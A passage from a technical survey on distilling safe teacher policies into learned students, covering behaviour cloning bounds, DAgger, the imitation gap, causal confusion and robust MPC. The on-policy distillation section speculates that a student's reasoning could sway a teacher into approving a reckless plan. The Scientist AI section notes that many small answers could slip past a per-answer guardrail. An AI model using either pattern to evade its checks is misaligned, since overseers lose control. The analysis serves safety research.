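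- **Spread-out data.** If the teacher's states vary smoothly in every direction, for example because of added noise, the records also show how to correct x. Under further smoothness conditions, the error bound for ordinary behaviour cloning then grows only linearly with T.

The random strategy can be unsafe because it occasionally produces very large errors. In a one-dimensional version of the problem, each step multiplies x by either 1.05 or −1.05, and the student, not knowing which, guesses the sign at random each time. A correct guess reduces x to zero, and a wrong one multiplies its size by 2.1. After ten steps, x is zero in all but one run in 1,024, but in that run it is about 1,700 times its original size. The average error, capped at 1, stays modest because large errors are rare.

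Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a four-dimensional version of their construction. They trained policies on 8,192 teacher runs and tested them for up to 32 steps. As training with ordinary behaviour cloning continued, loss on held-out teacher data fell while error in deployment rose. Diffusion policies did better, and executing their actions in chunks of four or eight did better still. Random actions eventually beat every learned policy, because the system's stability kept the errors from random actions from accumulating.

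Chunks are common in robotics, where they may help mainly by letting students with short memories imitate teachers whose actions depend on the past. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation with tests on four simulated and two real manipulation tasks. In simulation, executing one action at a time was usually best when the teacher reacted only to the current state. On a furniture-assembly task, changing the teacher made much more difference than measures against compounding errors. Zhang and co-workers had reported a lasting benefit from chunks even when the teacher reacted only to the current state, but Zeng and colleagues think this may reflect a small training set or a teacher that often failed. If Zeng and colleagues are right, chunks would bring little benefit when distilling a planner that uses only the current state,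 and would make the student slower to react to a new hazard.

### Students that cannot represent the teacher

Realizability often fails in distillation because the student is usually smaller than the teacher. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, ask how close training gets to the best student available. They measure closeness by the squared Hellinger distance, the sum of (√P(τ) − √Q(τ))² over all trajectories τ, where P and Q are the trajectory probabilities under the teacher and the student. If the teacher never causes some event, the student's probability of causing it is at most this distance.

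With logarithmic loss, the student that training selects can be worse than the best one by a factor proportional to T, even with unlimited data. A simple case shows how this affects safety. Suppose that runs last 1,000 tokens and only two students are available:

- Student A matches the teacher except in one run per million, where it gives every token half the probability it should. Its excess loss is 1,000 × log 2 in those runs, or about 0.0007 on average.
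- Student B matches the teacher except that it causes a disaster in 6 runs out of 10,000. The teacher never does. Student B's excess loss is only about 0.0006.

Training selects student B because student A's loss accumulates over every token of the rare run, even though student A's probability of a disaster is at most about one in a million. Foster and colleagues have a bound without this amplification, but it requires the student to be close to the teacher in χ²-divergence, a stricter measure that averages the ratio P/Q over the teacher's runs. Student A does not qualify, because it gives some runs a probability 2^1000 times lower than the teacher does.

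The problem can be worse than a factor of T. If every available student gives zero probability to something the teacher does, the logarithmic loss is infinite for all of them, and training may select an arbitrarily bad one. Rohatgi and colleagues fix this by mixing a little of the teacher's probability into the student's when computing the loss, which brings the factor back to roughly T. The method suits distillation because the teacher's probabilities are usually available.

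They also prove that no method that sums a separate loss for each step can avoid a factor of order T in general, even when given the teacher's exact policy. The proof gives limited cause for concern, because in the problem it uses, the best student's distance from the teacher is 2^(−T), which is still negligible for long runs after multiplying by T. The example for logarithmic loss does not have this limitation.

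A different estimator compares the probabilities that candidate students assign to whole runs, and it reduces the factor to a constant. But it requires finding the student that does best against its strongest rival, which is impractical for large networks. Access to the teacher's probabilities removes the need to search for a rival, but the method still multiplies T probability ratios together. Rohatgi and colleagues show that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can keep the factor constant as T grows, even for a simple class of linear models.

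### Rare disasters

Nearly all of these results concern the expected value of a capped cost. If a run's cost is defined as 1 when it contains a disaster and 0 otherwise, then R = 1, and the bound of Foster and colleagues implies that the student's probability of disaster exceeds the teacher's by at most 8 log(2|Π|/δ)/n.

The bound is valid but needs a lot of data. With a million possible policies and 95% confidence, keeping the added risk below one in a million takes about 140 million recorded runs. Reducing the chance that the bound fails from 5% to one in a million raises this only to about 230 million. Larger networks need far more data. A network with a million 32-bit parameters has up to 2^(32,000,000) settings, and with that count the bound is uninformative until there are about 180 million runs. Counting settings is crude, and networks usually learn from far less data than this suggests,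 but the evidence for that comes from average performance.

Randomness in the teacher matters less for disasters than for ordinary costs. It generally slows the improvement from 1/n to 1/√n, but the 1/√n term is proportional to the standard deviation of the total cost under the teacher. If the teacher causes a disaster with probability p, that standard deviation is at most √p, which is small for a safe teacher.

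This many runs are needed because a small set of records may not contain a rare hazard, as in the road example. The student's response to the hazard then depends on how it happens to generalise from other situations.

A designer who knows the hazard in advance can start the teacher's runs there. Suppose the hazard arises in one run in 10,000 whatever the agent does, and the teacher always handles it safely. With the same million policies and 95% confidence, 14,000 runs started at the hazard are enough to limit the student's failure rate there to 1%, so the overall risk from that hazard is at most one in a million. Reaching the same limit with ordinary runs would take about 10,000 times as much data. However, this method protects only against hazards the designer thought to include.

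## Labelling the states the student itself reaches

Behaviour cloning gives the student no guidance in states it reaches only through its own mistakes. If the teacher is still available, a designer can let the student act, record the states it reaches, and ask the teacher what it would have done in each. Ross and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm called DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), and most later on-policy training follows its pattern.

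### The DAgger algorithm

DAgger works in N rounds:

1. Start with an empty dataset and any student.
2. Run the system for T steps, ideally several times. At each step of round i, the teacher acts with probability βᵢ and the current student acts otherwise.
3. For every state in those runs, record the action the teacher would choose, even where the student was acting.
4. Add these records to the dataset, keeping everything from earlier rounds.
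5. Train a new student on the whole dataset and return to step 2.
6. After the last round, keep the student that does best in validation.

Ross and colleagues usually set β to 1 in the first round, so DAgger begins as behaviour cloning. After that, β can shrink gradually or drop straight to 0. Shrinking it gradually stops an inaccurate early student from filling the dataset with states that a better student would never reach.

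They tested DAgger on the video game Super Mario Bros., with a planner as the teacher. The planner always jumped well before an obstacle, so its records never showed Mario standing right against one. The cloned student often got stuck there, and training on more records did not help. DAgger's early students got stuck too, but the planner then labelled those states, and later students learned to jump free.

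### The guarantee and the recoverability constant

The analysis treats DAgger as a repeated game. In each round, the learner commits to a policy and then incurs a loss, and the loss function can change between rounds. The learner's regret is its average loss minus that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. With a no-regret algorithm, regret approaches zero as the number of rounds grows.

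In DAgger, the loss for a round is the imitation loss on the states that the current student visits. Retraining on all the data picks the policy that would have done best so far. If the loss is strongly convex, curving upwards like a bowl around a single minimum, this strategy has no regret. This means that the students' average loss, each measured on its own states, ends up at most slightly above the average loss of the best single policy over the states from all rounds. At least one student therefore does about that well on the states it reaches itself.

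If each step costs between 0 and 1, that student satisfies

J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + uTε + O(1),

where O(1) is a constant that does not grow with T. The recoverability constant u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the run if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. The theorem asks for a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT.

The proof replaces the teacher with the student one step at a time. It compares a run in which the student acts for the first t steps and the teacher acts for the rest with a run in which the student acts for one more step. The costs differ only if the student disagrees with the teacher at that extra step, and then by at most u. Summing these differences over T steps gives a bound of uTε.

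The theorem does not guarantee a small ε, because a single student has to imitate the teacher in all the states that earlier students reached, and a small network may fail to do so. A neural network's loss is also not convex in its weights, so the no-regret argument does not strictly apply to the students that most designers want to train.

If a car is keeping to a wide lane, the teacher can correct a bad turn of the wheel within a few steps. With u = 5, T = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, the added cost is at most 5 × 1,000 × 0.001 = 5, plus the constant. At the same error rate, the T²ε bound for behaviour cloning would be 1,000.

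If the road runs beside a cliff, one wrong action can forfeit the whole run. Then u equals T, and the bound is 1,000 again. A student can reach this bound by driving over the edge at the first step and agreeing with the teacher at every later step. It disagrees on only one step in 1,000 but loses the full 1,000.

The same holds if only disasters count. Suppose a disaster has cost 1 and everything else has cost 0. Then u is the largest increase in the probability of disaster from a single wrong action. If u is one in a million, the term uTε adds only one in a million to the risk. At the cliff u is 1, so the bound would hold even if disaster were certain.

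DAgger's correction is therefore weakest for irreversible harm, which many safety guarantees are meant to prevent. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) also object in *How to Guide Your Learner* that recoverability requires every suboptimal action to do little damage, which is often false where the risks are high. On-policy training also gives no special help with hazards that the student does not cause. In the earlier blocked-road example, blockages appear at the same rate whoever is driving, so the student is as likely as the teacher to encounter none in 500 steps.

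Knowing how the environment responds to actions helps more. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) shows that a learner with this knowledge can reduce the worst-case growth from T² to T^1.5 without questioning the teacher. At T = 1,000, this is about a 32-fold improvement, ignoring constants.

### Weighting states by the cost of a mistake

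DAgger's usual loss gives a disagreement with the teacher the same weight beside a cliff as in a wide lane. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) instead weights each state by how much reward would be lost by taking the worst available action there and then following the teacher. If ε now stands for this weighted loss, the student's total reward is at most Tε + O(1) below the teacher's.

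The constant u disappears from the formula, but the weights inside ε can be as large as T. The advantage is that a student can get a good bound by being accurate at the critical states, even if it is inaccurate elsewhere. In the paper's example, one student agrees with the teacher at every step except one, where it misses the only exit that matters and so gets no reward. Another disagrees almost everywhere but gets nearly the full reward. The first student has the lower disagreement rate, but the second has the lower weighted loss.

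Their algorithm VIPER applies this idea to decision trees, which choose an action through a series of threshold tests. It samples the dataset in proportion to the weights and trains a tree on that sample. The loss for trees is not convex, so VIPER has no such guarantee. It is meant to produce a student small enough to verify directly.

On the Atari game Pong, with the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as inputs, VIPER's decision tree needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, while DAgger's needed 7,967. Checking how far the inputs could change without changing the action took under 3 seconds per state for VIPER's tree and 36 to 40 seconds for DAgger's. For a neural network, a specialised verifier took 12 to 649 seconds on each of four states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

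Bastani and colleagues also distilled a network that played a simplified Pong, whose dynamics they knew exactly. The student, a 31-node tree, played perfectly in testing, but a solver found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle oscillated and could miss the ball. The original network did not fail from that position, so distillation had introduced the flaw. They added one node to the tree and then proved, in under 5 seconds, that the corrected tree never loses. The proof is about the student, so it does not depend on how closely the student matches the teacher.

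The other proofs were narrower. For a cart balancing a pole, the safety proof covered ten steps of a linear approximation. Neither the tree nor its network teacher was stable in the control-theory sense, so Bastani and colleagues had to distil a classical controller with a stability guarantee before they could verify stability near the upright position. Trees also grow quickly on harder tasks. The tree for a simulated running robot needed 9,757 nodes and still scored slightly below its teacher.

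### Sending an unfinished student into danger

Collecting labels beside a cliff requires letting a half-trained student drive there. Ross and colleagues could do this without harm in a kart-racing game. Their student stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of training. Until then, the game put the kart back in the middle of the track after each fall, a reset that a real vehicle doesn't have.

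Sharing control with the teacher reduces the danger but does not remove it, because the guarantee requires β to shrink toward zero. In the proof, the mixed runs approximately match the student's own only when β is well below 1/T. For a run of T = 1,000 steps, the teacher must therefore act less than once per run on average. If β halves each round, it does not fall below 1/T until round 11, and from then on the student chooses almost every action.

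A simulator solves this problem to the extent that it matches reality. Without one, the teacher can watch and take over when the student is about to make a costly mistake. In the scheme of Liu, Xu and colleagues, it takes over when the student's action would cost more than a threshold p. They bound the student's added cost by

pT + δεT²,

where δ is the share of steps on which the student's choice would still trigger a takeover, and ε is its error rate on the states where the teacher took over. With T = 1,000, p = 0.002, δ = 0.3% and ε = 1%, the bound is 2 + 30 = 32. It does not require recoverability, but somebody has to estimate what each action would cost. SafeDAgger and EnsembleDAgger use other signals to decide who should act.

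Liu, Xu and colleagues point out that human teachers who label actions without controlling the system lose direct feedback, which probably makes their labels worse.

### Asking the teacher about situations it would avoid

DAgger assumes that the teacher's label is right in every state the student reaches. But a safety proof often covers only the states that the teacher reaches from certain starting points, and the student may reach others.

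For example, if a student drives the reactor described earlier outside the set of starting points that its planner's guarantee covers, there may be no sequence of inputs that satisfies the planner's hard constraints. The planner then returns either no action or one without a guarantee. A designer can skip such states, which leaves the student untrained in them, or add a backup controller, which needs its own safety argument.

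A Bayesian agent has a similar problem, because Bayes' rule divides by the probability the agent gave to the history so far. If that probability is zero, the posterior is undefined. If it is tiny, the agent still answers, but perhaps based on a strange hypothesis. Suppose its main hypotheses have a combined prior of 99.9999% and give the history a probability of 10⁻¹², while a strange hypothesis with a prior of one in a million gives it 10⁻³. The strange hypothesis then has a posterior probability of 99.9%, and its predictions determine the labels.

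### On-policy distillation of language models

On-policy distillation applies DAgger's pattern to language models. The student generates text, and the teacher computes its own next-token probabilities at each point in that text. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Most versions use fresh text in each round instead of a growing dataset.

When the student only answers questions, its mistakes during training are just text, but in multi-step tasks they change the environment, and the teacher has to continue from the result. A planner might also return an error message when it can't handle a situation, but a language model doesn't, because it returns probabilities for any text.

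On-policy training can still do much better than training on fixed examples. *TCOD* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested students on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. The teacher, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on ALFWorld, solved 86% of the tasks of a familiar type. A 3-billion-parameter student solved 32% after supervised fine-tuning and 66% after on-policy distillation.

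With a general-purpose teacher and smaller students, however, training collapsed. The divergence from the teacher rose and success fell to nearly zero. Wang and colleagues blamed accumulating errors, and responded by training on only the first few steps of each task and gradually lengthening the runs. Two other groups later compared this curriculum with plain on-policy distillation:

| Source | Student | Plain, % of ALFWorld tasks solved | With curriculum, % |
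| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.3 | 24–25 |
| *State-OPD* | Qwen3-1.7B | 26.4 | 29.1 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | 65.7 | 81.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | 88.1 | 85.7 |

The rows are not exact replications because the teachers and training settings differ. But the other groups' plain versions did not collapse, and the curriculum made little difference for them, so the collapse seems to depend on the set-up.

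*State-OPD* (2026), the source of the second row, gives the best evidence that the teacher itself performs worse when it continues from the student's history. In its experiment, a Qwen3-32B teacher took over a task from a student partway through. The teacher saw the student's earlier actions and results, either with or without the student's reasoning. With a 4-billion-parameter student, removing the reasoning raised the teacher's success rate by 0.8 percentage points early in the task and by 20.3 points late in it.

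The student's reasoning also drew the teacher's probabilities towards the student's own. The measured reverse KL fell as the task went on, even though the teacher's guidance was getting worse. A low loss late in a run can therefore mean that the student's reasoning has misled the teacher. If that reasoning can also weaken the teacher's caution, a careful teacher might approve a reckless plan after reading enough of the student's justifications for it. These experiments measured only task success, so they do not show whether this happens.

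Hiding the student's reasoning from the teacher during training and sampling more responses where the student was uncertain together raised the 4-billion-parameter student's average success over three benchmarks from 26.1% to 31.7%. The comparison used one training run per method. *SAGE-OPD* (2026) instead adjusts how much the student relies on the teacher's signal at each turn.

Other methods let the teacher act during the run, as DAgger does through β. *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (2026) uses teacher steps to return the student to states familiar to the teacher. In *UOPD*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested when such help is most useful. Replacing one student action with the teacher's raised success on ALFWorld from about 14% to 26% when the teacher had given the student's action a low probability, but only to 16% when the step was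 chosen at random.

They then trained students with this kind of intervention, reducing the teacher's share of steps from 30% to 5%. On unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, success rose from 85.3% with plain on-policy distillation to 88.8%. Too much help from the teacher lowered success on the shopping benchmark WebShop, where reducing its share only from 50% to 30% gave 59.4%, compared with 69.3% under the lighter schedule. This fits the theory, which requires the student to take almost all of the steps by the end.

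Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained agents to fix software bugs, a task that can take 80 turns, in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*. Even after behaviour cloning, the student's histories grew less like the teacher's during a run, especially between turns 10 and 30. The researchers therefore collected runs in which the student started and the teacher took over at a random turn, and trained the student on the teacher's part. A 32-billion-parameter student trained on about 1,900 runs, half of them started by the student, solved 23 more of 500 test problems than one trained on 2,000 complete teacher runs.

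Their method does not have DAgger's no-regret guarantee, because the teacher takes its later steps in states that the student did not reach alone. They also kept only the runs in which the final code passed its tests. This improves the quality of the examples but discards the cases where the student did damage that the teacher could not repair.

### When recorded runs are enough

On-policy training does not always beat behaviour cloning. Foster and colleagues compare DAgger with their bound for cloning with logarithmic loss, for a deterministic teacher that the student can represent exactly. Ignoring constants, DAgger's bound has uT where the cloning bound has R, the range of a run's total cost over T steps. If every step can cost 1, then R = T, and DAgger's bound grows at least as fast with T as the cloning bound, even when u is 1. They also prove that, without further assumptions about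 the set of students, no interactive method can improve on cloning in general, even in forgiving environments.

That result counts whole runs, whereas Li and Zhang (2024) count labelled states in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*. Their version of DAgger picks one state from each of the student's runs, asks the teacher to label it and updates the student immediately. If such a label takes C times as much effort as one state in a recorded run, their bound is better than the one for cloning when C is well below R/u. In the lane-keeping example R/u is 200, so the interactive method has the better bound even if each label takes 20 times as much effort. Beside the cliff R/u is 1, so its bound is no better for any realistic C.

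On four simulated robots with runs of 1,000 steps, their method often matched or beat cloning while using half as many labels, although the gains were smaller on the easier tasks. For a machine teacher, C may be close to 1, because a planner does much the same calculation whether the teacher or the student reached the state. A human teacher's time may be much more expensive.

Interaction with the teacher helps more when the conditions for the cloning result fail. If the student cannot represent the teacher exactly, DAgger's guarantee still applies, with a larger ε. With continuous actions, on-policy training takes the student into slightly wrong states that are missing from the teacher's records, and the teacher's labels for those states teach the student how to correct its errors.

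## Teachers that know more than the student or keep learning

The results so far assume that the teacher's choices depend only on things the student can also see. Many teachers break this assumption. A planner working in a simulator can read the position of every obstacle from the simulator's memory, but the student will have only a camera.

### The imitation gap

Suppose an agent faces two closed doors, and a hazard is equally likely to be behind either one. The teacher knows where the hazard is and always opens the other door, but the student doesn't know where it is. Since the teacher opens each door in half of the recorded runs, the student with the lowest possible imitation loss opens each door with probability 1/2. It therefore meets the hazard half the time, no matter how many runs are recorded.

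In *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) use the term "imitation gap" for the difference between a student and a teacher that knows more than it does. They prove that the best imitator averages the teacher's action probabilities over the states that look the same to the student.

The student matches the averaged teacher perfectly, yet the probability of disaster rises from 0 to 50%, and the loss does not reveal this. The student's logarithmic loss here cannot fall below log 2, but a teacher that tossed a coin would give the same minimum. The earlier limits on bad events don't help either. They assume that the environment responds to an action in the same way whoever takes it, but as far as the student can tell, a door is always safe when the teacher opens it and safe only half the time when the student does.

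An informed teacher also gives no examples of caution. A teacher that already knows what is round the corner, for example, never slows down to look. The same problem arises in a game that Weihs and colleagues call Poisoned Doors. One door has a code lock and gives a reward of 1. One of the unlocked doors gives 2 and the rest give -2, but only the teacher knows which is which. With four doors, the imitator picks among the three unlocked ones at random and gets -2/3 on average. It would do better to work out the code by trial and error and get 1 every time, but the teacher never demonstrates this because it goes straight to the door that gives 2.

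Weihs and colleagues train the student to imitate the teacher only where it can reproduce the teacher's choices, and train it on reward elsewhere. This needs a reward that captures safety, and the teacher's guarantee doesn't cover behaviour learned from that reward. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) instead trains the informed teacher to stay close to the student. This narrows the gap between them but changes the teacher, so any proof about the original teacher would have to be redone.

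The gap also appears in the self-distillation of language models, where only the teacher sees extra text in its prompt. In *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter model continuing from partial solutions that had gone wrong recovered the right answer in 37% of cases by itself and in 77% with a reference solution in its prompt. No update to the student can remove all the resulting divergence, because the student never sees the reference. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review, describes experiments in which such privileged information lowered reasoning models' scores by up to 17% in relative terms, although it helped instruction-tuned models.

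Giving the teacher extra information does less harm when the student could work it out for itself. In the multilingual safety training described earlier, the teacher's extra text was mainly an English version of the request, which a student that reads both languages can largely reconstruct.

### Causal confusion

A student can go wrong even when it sees everything the teacher sees. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A student that sees the light can use it to predict the teacher's braking. But when the student drives, the light stays off until the student brakes, so it has no cue to start braking. A student trained with the dashboard covered has to watch for pedestrians instead, and drives well.

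Validation on held-out records can favour a student that performs worse when it acts. De Haan and colleagues cite a driving experiment by Dequan Wang and co-workers in a near-photorealistic video game. Students that saw the car's past positions predicted held-out actions better than students that didn't, but they drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions on average.

In de Haan and colleagues' tests, students that could see the previous action either needed many more records to catch up or never did. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes a case where copying an input exactly solves the training problem, so no amount of data removes the shortcut. It also notes that some researchers blame these failures on situations changing between training and deployment, rather than on causal confusion. It treats the problem as unsolved either way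 and describes querying the teacher as a general but resource-intensive remedy.

Queries help because they break the misleading correlation. When the student drives towards a pedestrian with the light off, the teacher's label is "brake", so the light no longer predicts the label. To save queries, de Haan and colleagues trained one network to act with any subset of its inputs hidden, and asked the teacher only about states where the subsets disagreed most. On two simple control tasks, this took far fewer queries than DAgger, which needed hundreds on one task and tens of thousands on the other to reach similar scores. The query method did not work on Atari games, where they had to pick the right subset by playing and comparing scores.

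### A student that learns from its own guesses

Hidden information causes a further problem when the student has a memory. In the records from the two doors, the door the teacher opened was always safe, so a sequence model trained on them learns that opened doors are safe. If it opens a door at random, it predicts with certainty that the door is safe, because it treats its own guess as evidence of what the teacher knew. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this a self-delusion.

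Over repeated choices, the delusion can outweigh real evidence. One of their examples has five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The teacher knows which is best, and plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The student starts out giving each machine a 20% chance of being the best.

Suppose the student tries machine 3 and wins nothing. A loss is three times as likely on an ordinary machine as on the best one, so the probability that machine 3 is best should fall to about 8%. But suppose the student also treats its own choice of machine 3 as if the teacher had made it. The teacher is six times as likely to choose machine 3 if it is the best, so the choice and the loss together double the odds that it is, and the probability rises to 33%. After three losses in a row, it is 67%.

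Ortega and colleagues ran three 20-round simulations of this student, and in two of them it settled on a wrong machine. The correct calculation leaves out the evidence from the student's own choice. If θ is the hidden fact, a the action and o the outcome, the two calculations are

action as evidence: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

action as intervention: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

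The notation do(a), from the theory of causality, means that something outside the model set the action, so the action carries no information about θ. With this change, all three simulated runs ended up mostly on the best machine.

A student can learn the second calculation by querying the teacher. The student acts, and the teacher, who knows θ, reports what it would have done. The student then trains to predict that report from its own history. Because the student chose its earlier actions without knowing θ, those actions don't help predict the report, so it learns to rely on outcomes.

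DAgger makes the same kind of query to cover unfamiliar situations, and its queries become less useful as the student gets better at predicting the teacher. Ortega and colleagues argue that when information is hidden from the student, the queries remain necessary however capable the network is. Records alone, even of every possible sequence, are not enough unless the designer adds assumptions about what was hidden. The problem is small when observations quickly reveal θ.

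Queries do not close the imitation gap. At the two doors, a student trained this way would correctly estimate a 50% chance that its chosen door hides the hazard, and would open it anyway. It is acceptable to lose a few rounds while learning which slot machine is best, but the first wrong door may be fatal. The 50% estimate is still useful, because a designer can make the student hand such decisions back.

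### Guarantees that depend on continued learning

Some teachers have guarantees only because they keep learning. Suppose the agent must now go through one of the two doors every day, the hazard never moves, and each encounter with it counts as a loss of 1. A learner that remembers what happened loses at most 1 in total, and 0.5 on average, however long the run.

If a student copies the learner's policy after it has found that the left door is safe, the student always goes left. In a new building, the left door is the wrong one half the time, so the student's expected loss over 1,000 days is 500. A copy of the first day's policy, which picks a door at random, has the same expected loss. Neither copy has the learner's regret bound. To keep it, the student has to imitate the learner's whole map from histories to actions. The same is true of regret bounds for infra-Bayesian agents, which reason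 with sets of probability distributions and plan for the worst one.

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained a transformer to imitate reinforcement-learning algorithms. They recorded the algorithms learning many different tasks, then trained the transformer to predict each action from the history before it. After training, the transformer's weights stay fixed, and it improves at a new task using the record of its own actions and rewards.

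In one test, the agent had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door in a 9×9 grid. Fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 possible tasks appeared in training, but the student became nearly optimal on mostly new tasks. A student trained only on experts that had finished learning failed to explore in most environments. This is another example of the imitation gap, because those experts already know where the key is.

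The student is not an exact copy of the source algorithms. It learned faster but finished slightly behind them. Some of the sources ran many copies of the agent in parallel, so each copy's record shows improvement that came partly from other copies' experience, which the student never sees. Laskin and colleagues also made the student learn faster by training it on every tenth episode of a single agent. Faster learning is useful in a game, but a teacher's guarantee may depend on trying each option often enough, and a student that skips most of the trials could lose that guarantee.

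Memory is another limit. Laskin and colleagues needed a context of two to four episodes for near-optimal learning. If a student forgets a hazard after c steps, it may repeat the mistake every c steps, so its total mistakes over T steps could grow in proportion to T/c while the teacher's stay bounded. *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (2026) compresses older history into a fixed-size memory and generally matches or beats the original method with much shorter contexts. A safety guarantee would require the compressed memory to keep the rare observations that reveal hazards.

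### Behaviour outside the training tasks

Laskin and colleagues tested one change of task with a teacher that does have a regret bound, UCB, which favours options whose value is still uncertain. There were ten options and 100 trials. The good options were usually odd-numbered in training and even-numbered in testing. The student did nearly as well as UCB. This is encouraging, but it is an average score under one kind of change, whereas a regret bound covers every problem in a class.

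The training histories also have to show the kind of learning the student will need. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey, warns that histories from tasks that never change may not teach a student to notice when its old experience is no longer valid. In the two-door building, a student that has seen only fixed hazards may keep using the left door after the hazard moves there.

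Algorithm distillation also requires running the teacher, which is impossible for the most idealised Bayesian agents. Meta-learning avoids this requirement by training a network with memory to do well on average over tasks drawn from the prior. The agent with the best average performance is Bayes-optimal by definition, so *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019) describes the resulting strategies as near-optimal "by construction".

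In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) compared meta-trained networks with Bayes-optimal agents on prediction and bandit tasks simple enough to make this possible. The networks behaved like the Bayes-optimal agents, and the two systems' internal computations were similar enough that each could approximately simulate the other.

This evidence covers tasks from the training distribution. A task with a prior probability of one in a million has a 90% chance of never appearing among 100,000 training tasks. The exact Bayesian learner would still adapt to it, but the network's behaviour would depend on how it generalises. Infra-Bayesian guarantees are even harder to pass on in this way, because they concern the worst environment in a set, and training on average performance gives that environment no special weight.

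To get around the problem, AISI asks for a language of hypotheses in which a computer could find the Bayes-optimal plan and its regret in time polynomial in the length of the description. A teacher that used such a language might not need distilling.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI in 2025 as a system that predicts without pursuing goals. Their 2026 version, the network described earlier, approximates an ideal Bayesian reasoner. Its training data distinguish established facts from people's claims, so the network can learn that someone said something without learning that it is true.

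The design deals with self-delusion by treating the network's released answers as interventions. An answer can change the predicted probability of later events, such as a market's reaction to a price forecast, but it is not evidence about the past.

Continued learning is more limited. The network is trained to match the ideal reasoner's beliefs given one fixed dataset, and new observations can change the weights only in a later training run. Until then, they can affect an answer only if they are included in the question's context.

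When training reaches its optimum, a loss of exactly zero, the network gives the ideal reasoner's answer to every question. A guardrail withholds any answer that the network predicts would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a threshold. Bengio and colleagues still have to assume that the network and guardrail together are safe over a whole deployment, because the guardrail judges one answer at a time. If 1,000 answers each raised the log-odds by 0.01 and the effects added up, the odds of harm would rise by a factor of about 22,000.

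Real training only approaches the optimum. Bengio and colleagues assume that as computation increases, the share of deployment questions on which the network differs noticeably from the optimum shrinks to zero. They acknowledge that after any finite amount of computation, the network may still be confidently wrong on rare questions, which could be the dangerous ones.

Their safety theorem, mentioned earlier, covers every stage before the optimum, but it promises less:

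probability that training has produced a dangerous network ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous networks among randomly initialised networks with about the same loss, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The proof takes only a few lines if we assume C is finite, so the safety case depends on both numbers being small.

To show how small R might be, Bengio and colleagues imagine a harm that requires 10,000 wrong safety judgements, each of which 1% of networks would make. If the errors were independent, the share of dangerous networks would be 10^(−20,000). But the theorem does not assume independence, and a distilled network's errors may well be related. If a single misconception caused all 10,000 errors, the share would be 1%. Bengio and colleagues also note that dangerous networks may not be rare if the harmful errors barely affect the loss.

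Nobody can compute C or R directly in practice. Bengio and colleagues suggest training many networks and searching those with similar losses for dangerous ones. Finding many dangerous networks would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it.

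## Giving the teacher a safety margin that absorbs the student's errors

A safety proof often covers only the exact actions the teacher would take, so it no longer applies if the student makes any error. To avoid this, control engineers design a teacher that stays safe even if something alters each of its actions slightly, then train a student whose errors are smaller than the alterations the teacher can tolerate. This is the clearest case of a safety proof carrying over from a teacher to a trained network, and it works whatever causes the student's errors.

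### Planning with room for error

The teacher in this work usually uses model predictive control (MPC). At every step, an MPC planner uses a model of the system to find the sequence of actions over the next N steps that minimizes an objective function while keeping all predicted states and actions within their limits. It carries out the first action, measures the new state and plans again. Each plan must end in a terminal set, a small region around the target where a simple controller can keep the system within its limits indefinitely.

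An ordinary planner may steer right up to a limit, because that often best meets its objective, and a small error can then push the system past the limit. Robust MPC plans with tighter limits than the real ones. These limits get tighter later in the plan, because an error has more time to affect distant predictions. The reactor planner of Hertneck and colleagues plans 180 steps ahead. It lets temperature and concentration vary by the full 0.2 at the start of the plan, but only by about 0.145 at the end.

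The teacher's margin has to allow for the student's errors as well as for uncertainty about the system. *Neural Networks for Fast Optimisation in Model Predictive Control* (Gonzalez Arango, Asadi and colleagues, 2023) describes a network trained to imitate a robust planner for an industrial polymerisation reactor, with no allowance for the network's errors. The network was 2,800 times faster than the planner, but its average constraint violation, though still small, was about ten times as large.

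### Why the student inherits the guarantee

For a planner that tolerates errors of up to η, the argument has three steps:

1. Start the system in any state where the planner can find a plan. The planner's theorem states that the system will stay within its limits if every action differs from the planner's by at most η. This holds even for the worst possible sequence of differences.
2. In any state, the student's action equals the planner's action plus some error. If that error is at most η in every state the student reaches, the theorem covers the student's run.
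3. The student therefore stays within the limits and settles in a region around the target. The size of that region depends on η.

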